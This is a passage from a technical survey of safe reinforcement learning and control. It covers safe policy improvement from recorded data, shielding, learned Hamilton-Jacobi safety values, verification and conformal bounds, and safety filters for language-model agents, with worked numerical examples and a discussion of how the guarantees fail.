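Petrik and colleagues therefore maximise the worst-case difference:

max over π, min over M, of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ]

where M ranges over the plausible models and ρ is the return. If the true model is among them, the chosen policy earns at least as much as the baseline. The proof takes one step. The baseline itself scores exactly zero, so the maximum can't be negative, and the true difference can't be smaller than the worst one. Adjusting the worst-case difference for the baseline makes this *robust baseline regret*, with the sign reversed.

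The best policy may have to be randomized. In one of the paper's examples, with two plausible models, the baseline earns 2 under the first model and 1 under the second. One alternative policy earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Each alternative gains 1 point under one model and nothing under the other, so neither guarantees an improvement. Choosing between them with equal probability gains half a point on average under both models.

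Petrik and colleagues prove that optimising this objective is NP-hard, even with rectangular uncertainty sets. The worst case is now the single model that minimises the difference between the new policy's return and the baseline's, so it can't be found one state at a time. This difficulty disappears if the designer knows exactly what the baseline's actions do, because the baseline's return is then a constant and maximising the difference amounts to solving an ordinary robust Markov decision process.

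Their practical algorithm treats the model as exact for every action the baseline takes, by setting the error bound for those actions to zero. They argue that the baseline generated the data, so its own actions are the best known. In a grid problem modelled on customers using a website, this approximation clearly improved on the baseline even with few samples, whereas optimising for the observed frequencies could do much worse than the baseline. The approximation also did best in most cases in a problem about buying and selling energy with a battery, where the physics was known and only the price movements were uncertain. The results are averages over 40 runs for the grid problem and five for the battery problem, so they are little guide to rare bad outcomes.

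Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, criticise the approximation because, if the baseline sometimes takes each available action, as theirs did, all the error bounds become zero and the algorithm ignores uncertainty. A further safety test could restore the guarantee, but it consistently failed in their experiments.

### Copying the baseline where data are few

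Laroche and colleagues use a rule that is quick to compute instead of maximizing the worst-case improvement over the baseline. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often the data contain each action in each state. If the count is below a threshold N∧, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated return among those that meet the threshold.

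With a threshold of 10, the rule might work out as follows in one state:

| Action | Times in the data | Estimated return | Baseline probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 150 | 24 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| D | 80 | 15 | 0.2 | 0 |

Action A has by far the highest estimated value, but three lucky outcomes could explain that. An algorithm that relied only on the estimates would always choose A. SPIBB uses the number of times an action appears in the data as a simple test of unfamiliarity, so it leaves A's probability at 10% and moves the remaining probability to C.

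The objective is to maximise the return in the estimated model, subject to this copying rule. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true return is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where ζ is an error term minus the improvement the estimated model predicts. The error term is inversely proportional to the square root of N∧. The proof assumes that the designer knows the baseline's probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the method to baselines the designer has to estimate from the records.

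In the main experiment, an agent had to cross a 5-by-5 grid. It moved in the intended direction 75% of the time and otherwise slipped sideways or backwards. The baseline's return was 0.4 and the best possible return was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues ran the experiment 100,000 times, generating a new dataset and training a new policy each time. They report the mean return and the *1%-CVaR* (conditional value at risk), which is the mean return over the worst 1% of runs.

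Ordinary learning from the records beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the records, and the algorithm planned from those few outcomes. The robust Markov decision process did even worse. Its policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were most plentiful and estimated errors smallest, rather than moving toward the goal.

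Another method, RaMDP, subtracts a penalty of κ/√N from the reward of an action with N examples. With κ at 0.003, its mean return was among the best, although some runs with small datasets were disastrous. At 0.002 or below it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 or above it ignored the goal. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs, except for slight losses at low thresholds with only ten trajectories. A variant, which may also take an action with few examples less often than the baseline does, performed better still, but the proof doesn't cover it.

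SPIBB's advantage depends on how good the baseline is. In randomly generated problems with 50 states, ordinary learning easily and safely beat a poor baseline, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When the baseline was already close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods remained safe in the worst 1% of runs.

Laroche and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated helicopter whose position and speed vary continuously, so no state occurs twice. They replaced the count with a measure of how many recorded states lay nearby in straight-line distance, and trained a neural network on 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps. Without the threshold, the network performed far worse than the baseline. With a threshold of 8 or more, it beat the baseline both on average and in the worst 10% of 300 runs. The guarantee doesn't extend to this version. Straight-line distance is a sensible measure of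 similarity for a helicopter's position and speed, but not for inputs such as camera images.

### What the proofs are worth in practice

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, tested the guarantees themselves and found that they need huge amounts of data to be useful. The error term in SPIBB's guarantee is

4V_max/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N∧) ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) )

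where V_max is the largest possible return. In the grid world, V_max is 1, γ is 0.95, and there are 25 states and four actions. With δ at 5% and a threshold of 10, the formula guarantees that the new policy loses no more than about 181 points to the baseline, in a task where no policy can earn less than 0 or more than 1. To limit the loss to 0.1, the threshold would have to be about 33 million, and SPIBB would copy the baseline for any action with fewer examples than that. The case for SPIBB at practical thresholds therefore rests on its experiments.

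Scholl and colleagues also found an error in one of the safety proofs in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019). That paper replaces the strict copying rule with a budget, so that the policy may change a little where data are scarce and a lot where they are plentiful. The proof assumes that uncertainty about the next step is never much greater than uncertainty about the present one, specifically that the expected error bound after one step is less than 1/γ times the present bound.

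Their counterexample is a state that leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the records contain N visits to the first state, each final state has N/n visits on average. Since the error bound grows as the count shrinks, it is at least √n times larger for the final states on average. With γ at 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of about 1.05, but two final states give 1.41. Scholl and colleagues also found no baseline and dataset in the randomly generated test problems that satisfied the assumption for any γ above 0.6.

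Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by also requiring that the new policy's actions look at least as good on average as the baseline's in every state. The corrected policy loses at most εG_max/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε is the budget and G_max the largest possible return. But the corrected algorithm performed best in the random problems with ε = 2 and δ = 1. With these settings, the theorem limits the loss to 40 points, in a task worth at most 1 point, with probability at least zero. Scholl and colleagues say they chose these settings for performance alone. The best performer in the SPIBB family in their tests was again a variant without a proof.

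### What a good average can hide

Even a guarantee with a tight bound would apply only to the average return. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) distinguishes this kind of safety, which is a property of a whole policy, from avoiding particular states and actions that cause catastrophes.

Suppose the baseline earns 50 points on every drive and never crashes. A new policy earns 52 points on 999 drives out of 1,000 and loses 1,000 points in a crash on the remaining one. Its average is 0.999 × 52 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 50.9. This improves on the baseline's average, so with enough data all three methods could approve the new policy. A fleet making 100,000 drives would then have about 100 crashes instead of none.

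The 1%-CVaR that Laroche and colleagues report would not reveal this either, because they calculate each trained policy's average return and then average the worst 1% of *policies*. If every training run produced the policy above, the worst 1% of policies would also average 50.9, while the worst 1% of *drives* would average about −53 because a tenth of those drives are crashes. The measure shows whether an unlucky dataset can lead to a bad policy, but not whether a policy that is good on average occasionally kills someone.

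Instead of guessing at a large enough crash penalty, the designer can calculate the probability of staying safe separately from the reward.

### Reaching the safe region as a return

The same equation can do this if the reward changes. The agent receives 1 for arriving in the safe region and nothing otherwise, and the run ends when it arrives or fails. There is no discounting, because a late arrival should count as much as an early one. The return of a run is then 1 if the agent arrives and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected return is the probability of arrival. The robust Bellman equation becomes

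V(s) = maxₐ min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′)

with V = 1 in the safe region and V = 0 in the failure set.

Suppose that in each step a car on an icy road reaches the safe region with probability at least 0.8, stays where it is with probability 0.1 and otherwise fails. In the worst case it arrives with probability exactly 0.8 and fails with probability 0.1. If it stays put, it faces the same odds again, so

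V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × V + 0.1 × 0

and V = 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The chance of arrival is higher than 0.8 because the car sometimes gets another try.

The worst-case analysis of continuous systems would exclude this state from the recoverable set because failure is possible. The robust version instead assigns it an 11% risk of failure, and the designer has to decide whether that is acceptable. To evaluate a given fallback policy rather than the best one, the designer replaces the maximum over actions with the fallback's action, as in the continuous case.

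### Joining the two guarantees

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this calculation to add a safety guarantee to SPIBB. They point out that SPIBB only assumes the baseline is safe. Where data are scarce, it copies the baseline's actions, including any dangerous ones.

The method needs the records, a list of unsafe states and target states, and knowledge of which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. It first puts an interval around each transition probability. Its half-width is √( ln(2/δ_T) / 2N ), where N is the number of recorded examples of the action in that state and δ_T is the permitted error probability divided by the number of transitions. Frozen Lake, one of the test problems, is a slippery grid of 64 squares with holes in the ice. Each square allows four moves with up to three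 outcomes each, so there are at most 768 transitions. With a total error probability of 10%, an action with 100 examples gets intervals of about ±0.22, and one with 10,000 examples gets about ±0.02.

The method then computes the worst-case probability of reaching a target without failure after each action. It permits an action only if this probability is greater than 1 − θ. The icy-road action, with a probability of 0.89, would be permitted if θ were 0.2 but not if it were 0.1. The permitted actions form the *shield*, which restricts the policy while it is being computed, unlike safety filters that act while the system runs.

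Finally, the method removes forbidden actions from the baseline and shares their probability equally among the permitted ones. It then runs SPIBB with this shielded baseline, so the new policy copies a safer policy where data are scarce. Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 90% in their experiments, every permitted action leaves a chance greater than 1 − θ of reaching a target, provided that every state has at least one such action.

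This promise holds only if the agent acts as safely as possible after the action in question. Suppose a car can drive a lap, which earns reward but ends in a crash with probability 0.1, or drive to the pits, which is always safe. After a lap without a crash, the car could still go to the pits, so a lap leaves a 90% chance of safety and is permitted each time with θ at 0.2. A policy that always chooses another lap therefore uses only permitted actions, yet it has a 65% chance of crashing within ten laps and is certain to crash eventually. This means that θ doesn't limit the policy's total risk. Galesloot and colleagues say that they disregard past risk to keep the computation tractable.

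The guarantee also ends when the agent reaches a target, and the target need not be a safe region. In Wet Chicken, another of the test problems, a boat receives more reward the closer it gets to a waterfall. The target is the row of squares next to the edge, where turbulence can carry the boat over. Choosing this target repeats the error of labelling every state more than 10 metres from the wall as safe regardless of speed.

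The return guarantee compares the new policy with the shielded baseline. If the shield forbids the original baseline's highest-return action, the new policy may get a lower return than the original did. If each guarantee has up to a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both hold could be as low as 80%.

Galesloot and colleagues ran experiments on four problems, repeating each 1,000 times. The largest was a simplified Pac-Man with about 118,000 states. With small datasets, SPIBB earned more reward with the shield than without it, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake with few data, neither agent reached the goal, but the shielded one avoided the holes while the unshielded one took unsafe actions. With large datasets, the two performed about equally.

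These results support the shield as a remedy for scarce data, but they are weaker evidence about safety. Galesloot and colleagues infer safety from the average return because only unsafe states carry a negative reward. A negative average proves that the policy sometimes fails, but a policy can also fail sometimes and still have a positive average. If reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and falling into a hole earned −1, an agent that fell into a hole in 20% of attempts and reached the goal in the rest would average 0.6.

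When data are scarce, the intervals can be so wide that no action in some states passes the threshold. The algorithm then permits the least risky action and any others nearly as safe, but the guarantee no longer applies. With more data, the intervals shrink and the shield permits more actions, including some that lower the return. As a result, the shielded baseline got worse in some problems as the dataset grew. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen thresholds that worked well for small datasets and kept them fixed.

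A month later, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presented a shield for agents that keep learning while they act. It also builds a robust Markov decision process from sampled transitions. Under assumptions that the paper describes as mild, the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe in that process. The agent's best achievable return therefore approaches the best safe return as the learned model improves, and the safety guarantee holds with high confidence throughout learning.

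## Learned approximations for systems too large to compute exactly

The shields described at the end of the last section need a finite list of states, and grid methods for computing V can handle at most about six state variables. A 128 by 128 pixel colour image contains 49,152 numbers. For systems of that size, designers train a neural network to estimate the safety value, and must then determine how far to trust the estimate.

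### Learning the safety value by trial and error

Reinforcement learning usually estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves its estimate a little towards

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Standard model-free reinforcement learning needs only recorded steps, not the equations of motion. But it adds up rewards, whereas safety depends on the worst moment. Suppose a car's distance from the nearest obstacle is checked four times on each of two drives. It is 9, 5, 1 and 6 metres on the first drive, and 4 metres at every check on the second. The distances add up to 21 on the first drive and 16 on the second, so an agent rewarded with the distance at each check would prefer the first drive, even though the car came within a metre of an obstacle. Comparing the smallest distance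 on each drive, 1 metre and 4 metres, correctly ranks the second as safer.

In discrete time and without disturbances, the safety value satisfies

V(s) = min{ l(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

where l(s) is the present margin and s′ is the state that action a leads to. This equation is a poor learning target because it can have many solutions. If a parked car stays 5 metres from the wall, its next state is the same as its present one and the equation becomes V = min{5, V}, which every number up to 5 satisfies. A network that starts with an estimate of −3 will keep it forever.

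Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem learnable with a discount factor γ. The result is the *discounted safety Bellman equation*:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

With γ at 0.9, one update moves the parked car's estimate from −3 to 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.2. Each update multiplies the error by 0.9, so the estimate converges to 5. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. If the episode ends, only the present margin counts. The method in the 2019 paper learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. For systems with a disturbance, the version in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes the worst-case disturbance for each action.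 Ganai and colleagues note that this requires learning an additional model or a policy for the disturbance.

Discounting can make a doomed state look safe. In the earlier example of a car moving at 8 m/s, 7 metres from the wall, even full braking leaves it 1 metre too far forward under the worst disturbance. Its true safety value is therefore −1 at every moment of the stop. With half-second steps, the discounted equation gives different values:

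| Seconds from now | Margin in metres | V with γ = 0.9 | V with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.40 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | −0.33 | −0.93 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.76 | −0.98 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.95 | −0.995 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With γ at 0.9, the current margin of 7 metres outweighs a crash less than two seconds away. The discounted value approaches the true value as γ approaches 1, so designers often raise γ gradually during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that keeps the boundary between positive and negative values where it would be without discounting.

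*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) proves that discounting is conservative if the system also has to reach a target. An episode that ends before the system arrives counts as a failure, so a lower γ can only remove states from the reach-avoid set. The proof covers the exact solution of the discounted equation, not a neural network's approximation of it.

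Hsu and colleagues also compared their reach-avoid method with the usual sum of rewards. In their test, a point moved steadily upwards and could steer left or right to reach a box while avoiding obstacles. The summed version found a decent set of safe starting points only with a well-chosen collision penalty, and even then its paths often passed close to the obstacles. When two thin obstacles blocked the centre, the summed version steered into them from below, while the reach-avoid version was correct almost everywhere. The researchers suspect that the value changes so abruptly at the obstacles' top edge that the reward for reaching the target hardly spreads to the states below.

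### Training a network on the equation itself

Bansal and Tomlin (2021) took another approach in *DeepReach*, which uses no recorded steps. The designer supplies the equations of motion, and the network takes a state s and a remaining time τ and returns an estimate of V. Training repeats four steps:

1. Choose states and times at random.
2. Compute how the network's output changes with each input.
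3. Insert these derivatives into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality and measure how far the result is from zero. This is the *residual*.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the residual.

Training starts with short times and works up to long ones. Later versions write V as l(s) + τN(s, τ), where N is the network, so that V equals the margin l(s) when no time is left. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), memory use and the computation needed for training depend mainly on how complicated V is rather than on the number of state variables. But *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) criticises DeepReach for needing a lot of data to locate the edge of the safe set in complicated systems. DeepReach also needs the Hamiltonian, the best rate of change of V that the controller can guarantee despite the disturbance. *Implicit DeepReach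 Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) extends DeepReach to systems that lack a usable formula for the Hamiltonian by computing it numerically during training.

No network brings the residual to zero everywhere, and DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out that a positive residual pushes the learned value above the true one, which can make unsafe states look safe, while a negative residual only makes the filter more cautious.

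In the braking car example, at 8 m/s, the dangerous formula d − v²/10 has a residual of 1.6 and the overcautious formula d − v²/6 has a residual of −2.7. DeepReach's training rule uses only the size of the residual, so it would favour the dangerous formula at this speed.

ConDR pushes the residual below −ε, where ε is a chosen safety margin, and its formula for V cannot exceed the present margin l(s). Further terms in the training objective keep the network from classing every state as unsafe. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of the shifted equation lies below the true V by no more than ετ. If ε is 0.1 metres per second and the horizon is 2 seconds, the gap is at most 0.2 metres. They compared ConDR with DeepReach and MADR, a variant that also learns from planned trajectories against a hostile disturbance. The test systems had 3 to 13 dimensions and included a quadrotor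 and aircraft avoiding each other. ConDR had the lowest rate of unsafe states classed as safe and the fewest collisions, with only slightly more interventions.

The trained network only approximates that exact solution, so it can be wrong. If its residual never exceeds some δ, it overestimates the value by at most δ times the horizon, and raising the filter's threshold by that amount restores the guarantee. But the designer can only estimate δ from a finite sample of states, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

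### When a learned value promises too much

Hsu and colleagues measured how often a learned value predicted that the system would reach its target safely but the learned policy then failed. This *false-success rate* was 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars, 20% for a lunar lander, and 23.3% for a game in which one car tried to reach a target before another caught it. Ganai and colleagues mention another problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data.

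One remedy is to simulate the learned policy instead of relying on the value, just as Bastani's filter simulates its fallback. For the two cars, this reduced the false-success rate to zero because the simulator was exact.

Simulation is a less reliable test of safety when the disturbance can respond to the agent. In the game, Hsu and colleagues took states from which the attacking car beat the learned defender and searched for better defenses, trying 59,049 sequences of moves in each round of the search. In 33% of these states, they found a sequence that beat the attacker. Winning against the learned defender therefore did not show that the attacker was safe, because the learned defender did not always play the best defense.

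### Safety values from camera images

Some failures, such as sweets sliding out of an open bag, are easy to see but hard to describe with equations. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy address these failures with *latent safety filters* in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. The filter computes V inside a *world model*, a network that learns from recordings to predict the results of a robot's actions.

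- An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z, the *latent state*, and a second network predicts the next z after each action.
- People label recorded images in which a failure is visible. A classifier learns from them to give a positive margin l(z) to safe states and a negative one to failures.
- Reinforcement learning solves the discounted safety equation with z in place of s. It runs entirely on the world model's predictions, so this stage causes no real spills.

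At run time, the filter predicts the next latent state for the proposed action and overrides the action if V at that state is at or below a threshold. The designers set this threshold at 0.3 or 0.4 instead of zero to allow for errors. If the model predicts several possible next states, the equation averages over them instead of taking the worst, so it does not guarantee safety under every disturbance within a bound. The paper mentions taking the worst of several samples as a more cautious option.

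The first test was a simulated car steering around an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve on a grid for comparison. The filter received only images and the car's heading. It wrongly classed 0.3% of all states as safe, which was about 1.4% of the unsafe states. A network trained on the exact position made this error more often, in 1.1% of all states. The image-based fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 states in which the exact policy could avoid it.

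In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them, though it was allowed to touch and tilt them. In one recorded failure, the classifier reacted only at step 28, after the blocks had fallen, whereas V turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The unfiltered policy toppled a block in 36% of 50 trials and the filtered one in 20%. Filtering also raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. A comparison filter that limited the estimated risk of failure had violations in 22% of trials at its stricter setting, but left the task unfinished in 70%.

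The last test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, 150 of them demonstrations that ended in a spill. An intentionally poor policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's, whose bags were stiffer.

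The M&M's result shows that a filter can fail dangerously when its data are incomplete. In the car experiment, missing data instead made the filter too cautious. When the world model's training data contained no right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. A designer therefore cannot assume that gaps in the training data will make the filter cautious. Seo and colleagues address this problem with an uncertainty detector.

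Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal safety guarantees, because the world model, the classifier and the learned V can all be wrong. Even a perfect V would guarantee safety only in the world as the model represents it.

### Verifying the network

A learned safety value doesn't have to equal the true one. For a known model, it is enough to prove two conditions:

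- Every state with a positive learned value lies outside the failure set.
- From every such state, the fallback leads to another state with a positive learned value, whatever the disturbance within the bound.

The states with positive values then form a forward-invariant set under the fallback. To prove this, a verifier computes bounds for a whole box of states at once. Testing a million random states is not enough, because a violation may lie between them.

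The overcautious formula d − v²/6 can stand in for a learned value. Across all states between 10 and 11 metres from the wall with speeds between 6 and 7 m/s, its lowest value is 10 − 49/6, or about 1.8. After 0.1 seconds of full braking under the worst disturbance, the car is at least 9.32 metres from the wall and moving at no more than 6.6 m/s, so the value is above 2. This one calculation covers infinitely many states. For a neural network, the verifier passes such bounds through the network layer by layer.

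Near the edge of the safe set, the bounds may be too loose to be conclusive, so the verifier splits the box into smaller ones. If it finds a state that violates the safety conditions, the designer can add that state to the training data and train the network further. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang et al., 2025) applied formal verification to learned safety values on nine benchmark tasks.

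Splitting boxes takes much more computation as the number of dimensions grows, and the proof holds only for the model that the verifier used. For the Skittles bag, that would be the learned world model, so a successful proof would show only that the robot never spills the sweets in that model.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses past prediction errors to bound the next one with a statistical guarantee, even when the true dynamics are unknown. It works for any model and any error distribution. The designer takes n recorded runs that were not used for training and gives each a score, such as how many metres the car overshot its predicted stopping point. For an error rate α, the designer sorts the scores in ascending order and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound.

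With 99 calibration runs and an error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score (100 × 0.95 = 95). If the next run comes from the same conditions as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, and so not exceeding the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 metres, the designer can add 0.8 metres to every predicted stopping distance, and the car will stop within the increased distance with 95% probability. With 19 runs the threshold would be the largest score, and with fewer than 19 no finite threshold would achieve a 5% error rate.

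The 95% is an average over all the conditions in the data. If 4% of drives take place on ice, the bound could fail on every one of them and still hold on at least 95% of drives overall. The 95% rate is also not guaranteed if conditions change after the calibration runs.

A filter also needs bounds that hold at every step of a trajectory at once. The simplest solution is to divide the permitted error rate among the steps, so a total of 10% over 50 steps allows 0.2% per step. With 1,000 calibration runs, the threshold at each step is then the second-largest error, so a few unusual runs can make the bounds very wide. Another solution is to score each trajectory by its largest weighted error and choose the weights to keep the bounds small.

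### Conformal bounds combined with reachability

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) combines these bounds with forward reachability. Its method, ReCORS, learns a model of the dynamics and trains a policy for high reward and provable safety. The training objective penalises wide uncertainty intervals and predicted states too close to failure. The horizon starts short and lengthens as training proceeds.

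After training, Ma and colleagues use 1,000 recorded trajectories to find out how far the model's predictions may be off. They then predict the policy's trajectory from each of 2,000 new starting states and surround every predicted state with a region of the corresponding size. A starting state passes if none of its regions touches the failure set. If p is the share that pass and N is the number of starting states, the guaranteed probability of a safe run is

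( p − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ) ) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

The square root accounts for random variation in the choice of starting states. With α at 10% and δ at 5%, as in the experiments, the guarantee cannot exceed (1 − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%, even if every starting state passes. A smaller α would raise this limit but widen the regions, so fewer starting states would pass.

The theorem also assumes that the 90% coverage holds for every starting state, whereas ordinary conformal prediction guarantees it only on average. If the errors were concentrated in the states that passed, the designer would have to subtract 10 percentage points instead of multiplying by 0.9. This makes little difference when nearly all states pass, but when only half do, it lowers that part of the calculation from 45% to 40%.

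The experiments covered seven settings, including balancing a pole, following a lane, flying a drone and steering a simulated car with 72-dimensional observations. In the pole task, ReCORS had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the five comparison methods had one beyond 20 steps (1 second). Some comparison methods matched its guarantees in the drone tasks, but only because their drones learned to stay almost in place. Where other methods earned more reward than ReCORS, they were much less safe.

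ReCORS rarely violated a constraint in test runs longer than the verified horizon. However, its guarantee covers only that horizon and doesn't require the trajectory to end in a safe region, so a system could be about to fail at that point. The method also assumes that the policy observes the full state, but a robot with a camera does not.

### Guardrails for language-model agents

Agents built on large language models can steer a car or spend money through the text they write. A typical guardrail classifies the text and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that blocking is not always safe, because a car heading for an obstacle crashes if its agent refuses to act. They built a safety filter for language model agents using the same discounted safety equation as for robots.

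The filter's state is the language model's internal encoding of the recent text. The failure set refers to outcomes in the world rather than to forbidden words, and the fallback is a small language model that the researchers trained to choose safe actions. They tested three simulated tasks:

| Task | What the text describes | Failure set | What the fallback does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | The car's position, heading and nearby obstacles | Collisions and leaving the road | Chooses a steering direction |
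| Shopping | The web page with the cart | A cart over $50 at checkout | Changes the contents of the cart |
| Advising a driver | The driving situation | Collisions and leaving the road | Writes advice to the driver |

In the shopping task, suppose the budget is $50 and the cart holds items at $20, $15, $12, $10, $9, $8 and $6, totaling $80. The agent can remove only two more items before checkout. Removing the two most expensive leaves $45, so V is $5. If the agent removes the $6 item first, the lowest total it can still reach is $54, so V is −$4. The purchase is then certain to exceed the budget, although nobody has paid yet. A guardrail that checks only whether the next action overspends would let the agent remove the $6 item.

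In the driving task, the trained fallback reached the goal safely in 77.3% of trials and failed in 18.8%. A filter with access to the car's true state reached the goal in 85.2%. GPT-5, prompted to act as a safety filter with minimal thinking, reached it in 39.5%, though this result may not hold for later models. In the shopping task, the fallback and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. The small model succeeded with five before training, but a difference of two carts is weak evidence that training helped.

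The researchers also tested a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a failure, and stopped the car if so. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended as soon as it intervened, whereas a moving car cannot stop instantly. Giving it a good recovery policy barely helped, because it reacted too late for the car to recover.

Drivers may ignore advice, which adds another source of uncertainty. In one version, a second language model played a driver who listened only to urgent warnings. The trained adviser raised this driver's success rate from 42.9% to 53.3%. Unlike a real adviser, however, it was given the correct manoeuvre in its prompt, taken from the filter with access to the true state.

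The remaining guarantee applies only to the true V. If the true V of a latent state is not negative, some policy can keep the agent out of the failure set, provided that the encoding captures the real situation. If the text leaves out an obstacle, a safe road and a blocked one can have the same encoding. The trained filter has no such guarantee. In the driving task, its monitor passed as safe 44% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover. The filter also covers only the failure set on which it was trained, and training requires a simulator that reports real outcomes reliably. Many tasks for language-model agents still lack one.

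## How the guarantee fails and what a detector has to do

A learned filter can fail because its network estimates V badly. Even with the exact V, a filter can fail if another assumption behind the proof that the car never hits the wall is false. The proof also assumes a correct disturbance bound, a known state, a complete failure set, a working fallback and a safe start. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) doubt that designers can be sure of all these assumptions outside the laboratory. They consider provable guarantees virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions, because nobody can list everything in a robot's surroundings that affects its learned components. They want robots to monitor themselves while they run.

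### A disturbance larger than the bound

The braking car needs 8 metres to stop from 8 m/s if the disturbance is at most 1 m/s², as its designer assumed. Suppose the disturbance is really 2.5 m/s². Full braking at 5 m/s² then slows the car by only 2.5 m/s², and if it starts braking 8 metres from the wall, it hits the wall at

√(8² − 2 × 2.5 × 8) = √24, or about 4.9 m/s.

If the designer had assumed 2.5 m/s² from the start, the filter would have braked 64/5 = 12.8 metres from the wall, and the car would have stopped in time. But at 8 metres from the wall, the highest permitted speed would fall from 8 to 6.3 m/s, even on a dry, level road.

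The operator would see V fall while the car brakes fully, which can't happen if the bound is correct. With a disturbance of 2.5 m/s², V falls at 3 m/s when the car is moving at 8 m/s.

Fisac and colleagues test the bound by subtracting the predicted rate of change from the measured one. The difference, called the *residual*, measures the disturbance. If the model predicts a deceleration of 5 m/s² and the car decelerates at only 2.5 m/s², the disturbance is 2.5 m/s². Noise limits how quickly this test works. If each speed reading can be off by 0.05 m/s, two readings 0.1 seconds apart give an acceleration that can be off by 1 m/s², which equals the bound. Taking the readings 0.5 seconds apart reduces the error to 0.2 m/s².

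At 8 metres from the wall, even a perfect test comes too late, because the car is already braking as hard as it can. The car has to test the bound while it still has room, for example by braking hard for a moment 30 metres away. A slope or a headwind affects the residual all the time, but poor grip may show up only when the car brakes hard. A good result applies only to the stretch of road where the car ran the test.

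### A state estimate that is wrong

The filter calculates V from the estimated state. If the sensor reports 8 metres when the wall is 6 metres away, a car moving at 8 m/s can hit the wall at √(64 − 8 × 6) = 4 m/s, even if the disturbance stays within its bound. Fisac and colleagues avoided this problem in their flight experiments by getting the quadrotor's full state from a motion-capture system, which a car on a public road doesn't have.

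The operator may see nothing unusual before the crash, because the displayed V is wrong in the same way as the distance. A simple test checks whether the distance falls at the rate the speed implies, which is 0.8 metres every 0.1 seconds at 8 m/s. This catches a sensor that freezes or jumps, but finding a constant error of 2 metres takes a second, independent sensor.

If the designer knows how large the errors can be, the filter can allow for them. With errors of up to 0.5 metres in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed, the car needs 0.5 + 8.5²/8, or about 9.5 metres, instead of 8. But a network that recognises obstacles in camera images has no such limit on its errors. It may report an empty road when the camera shows a type of obstacle that was not in its training data.

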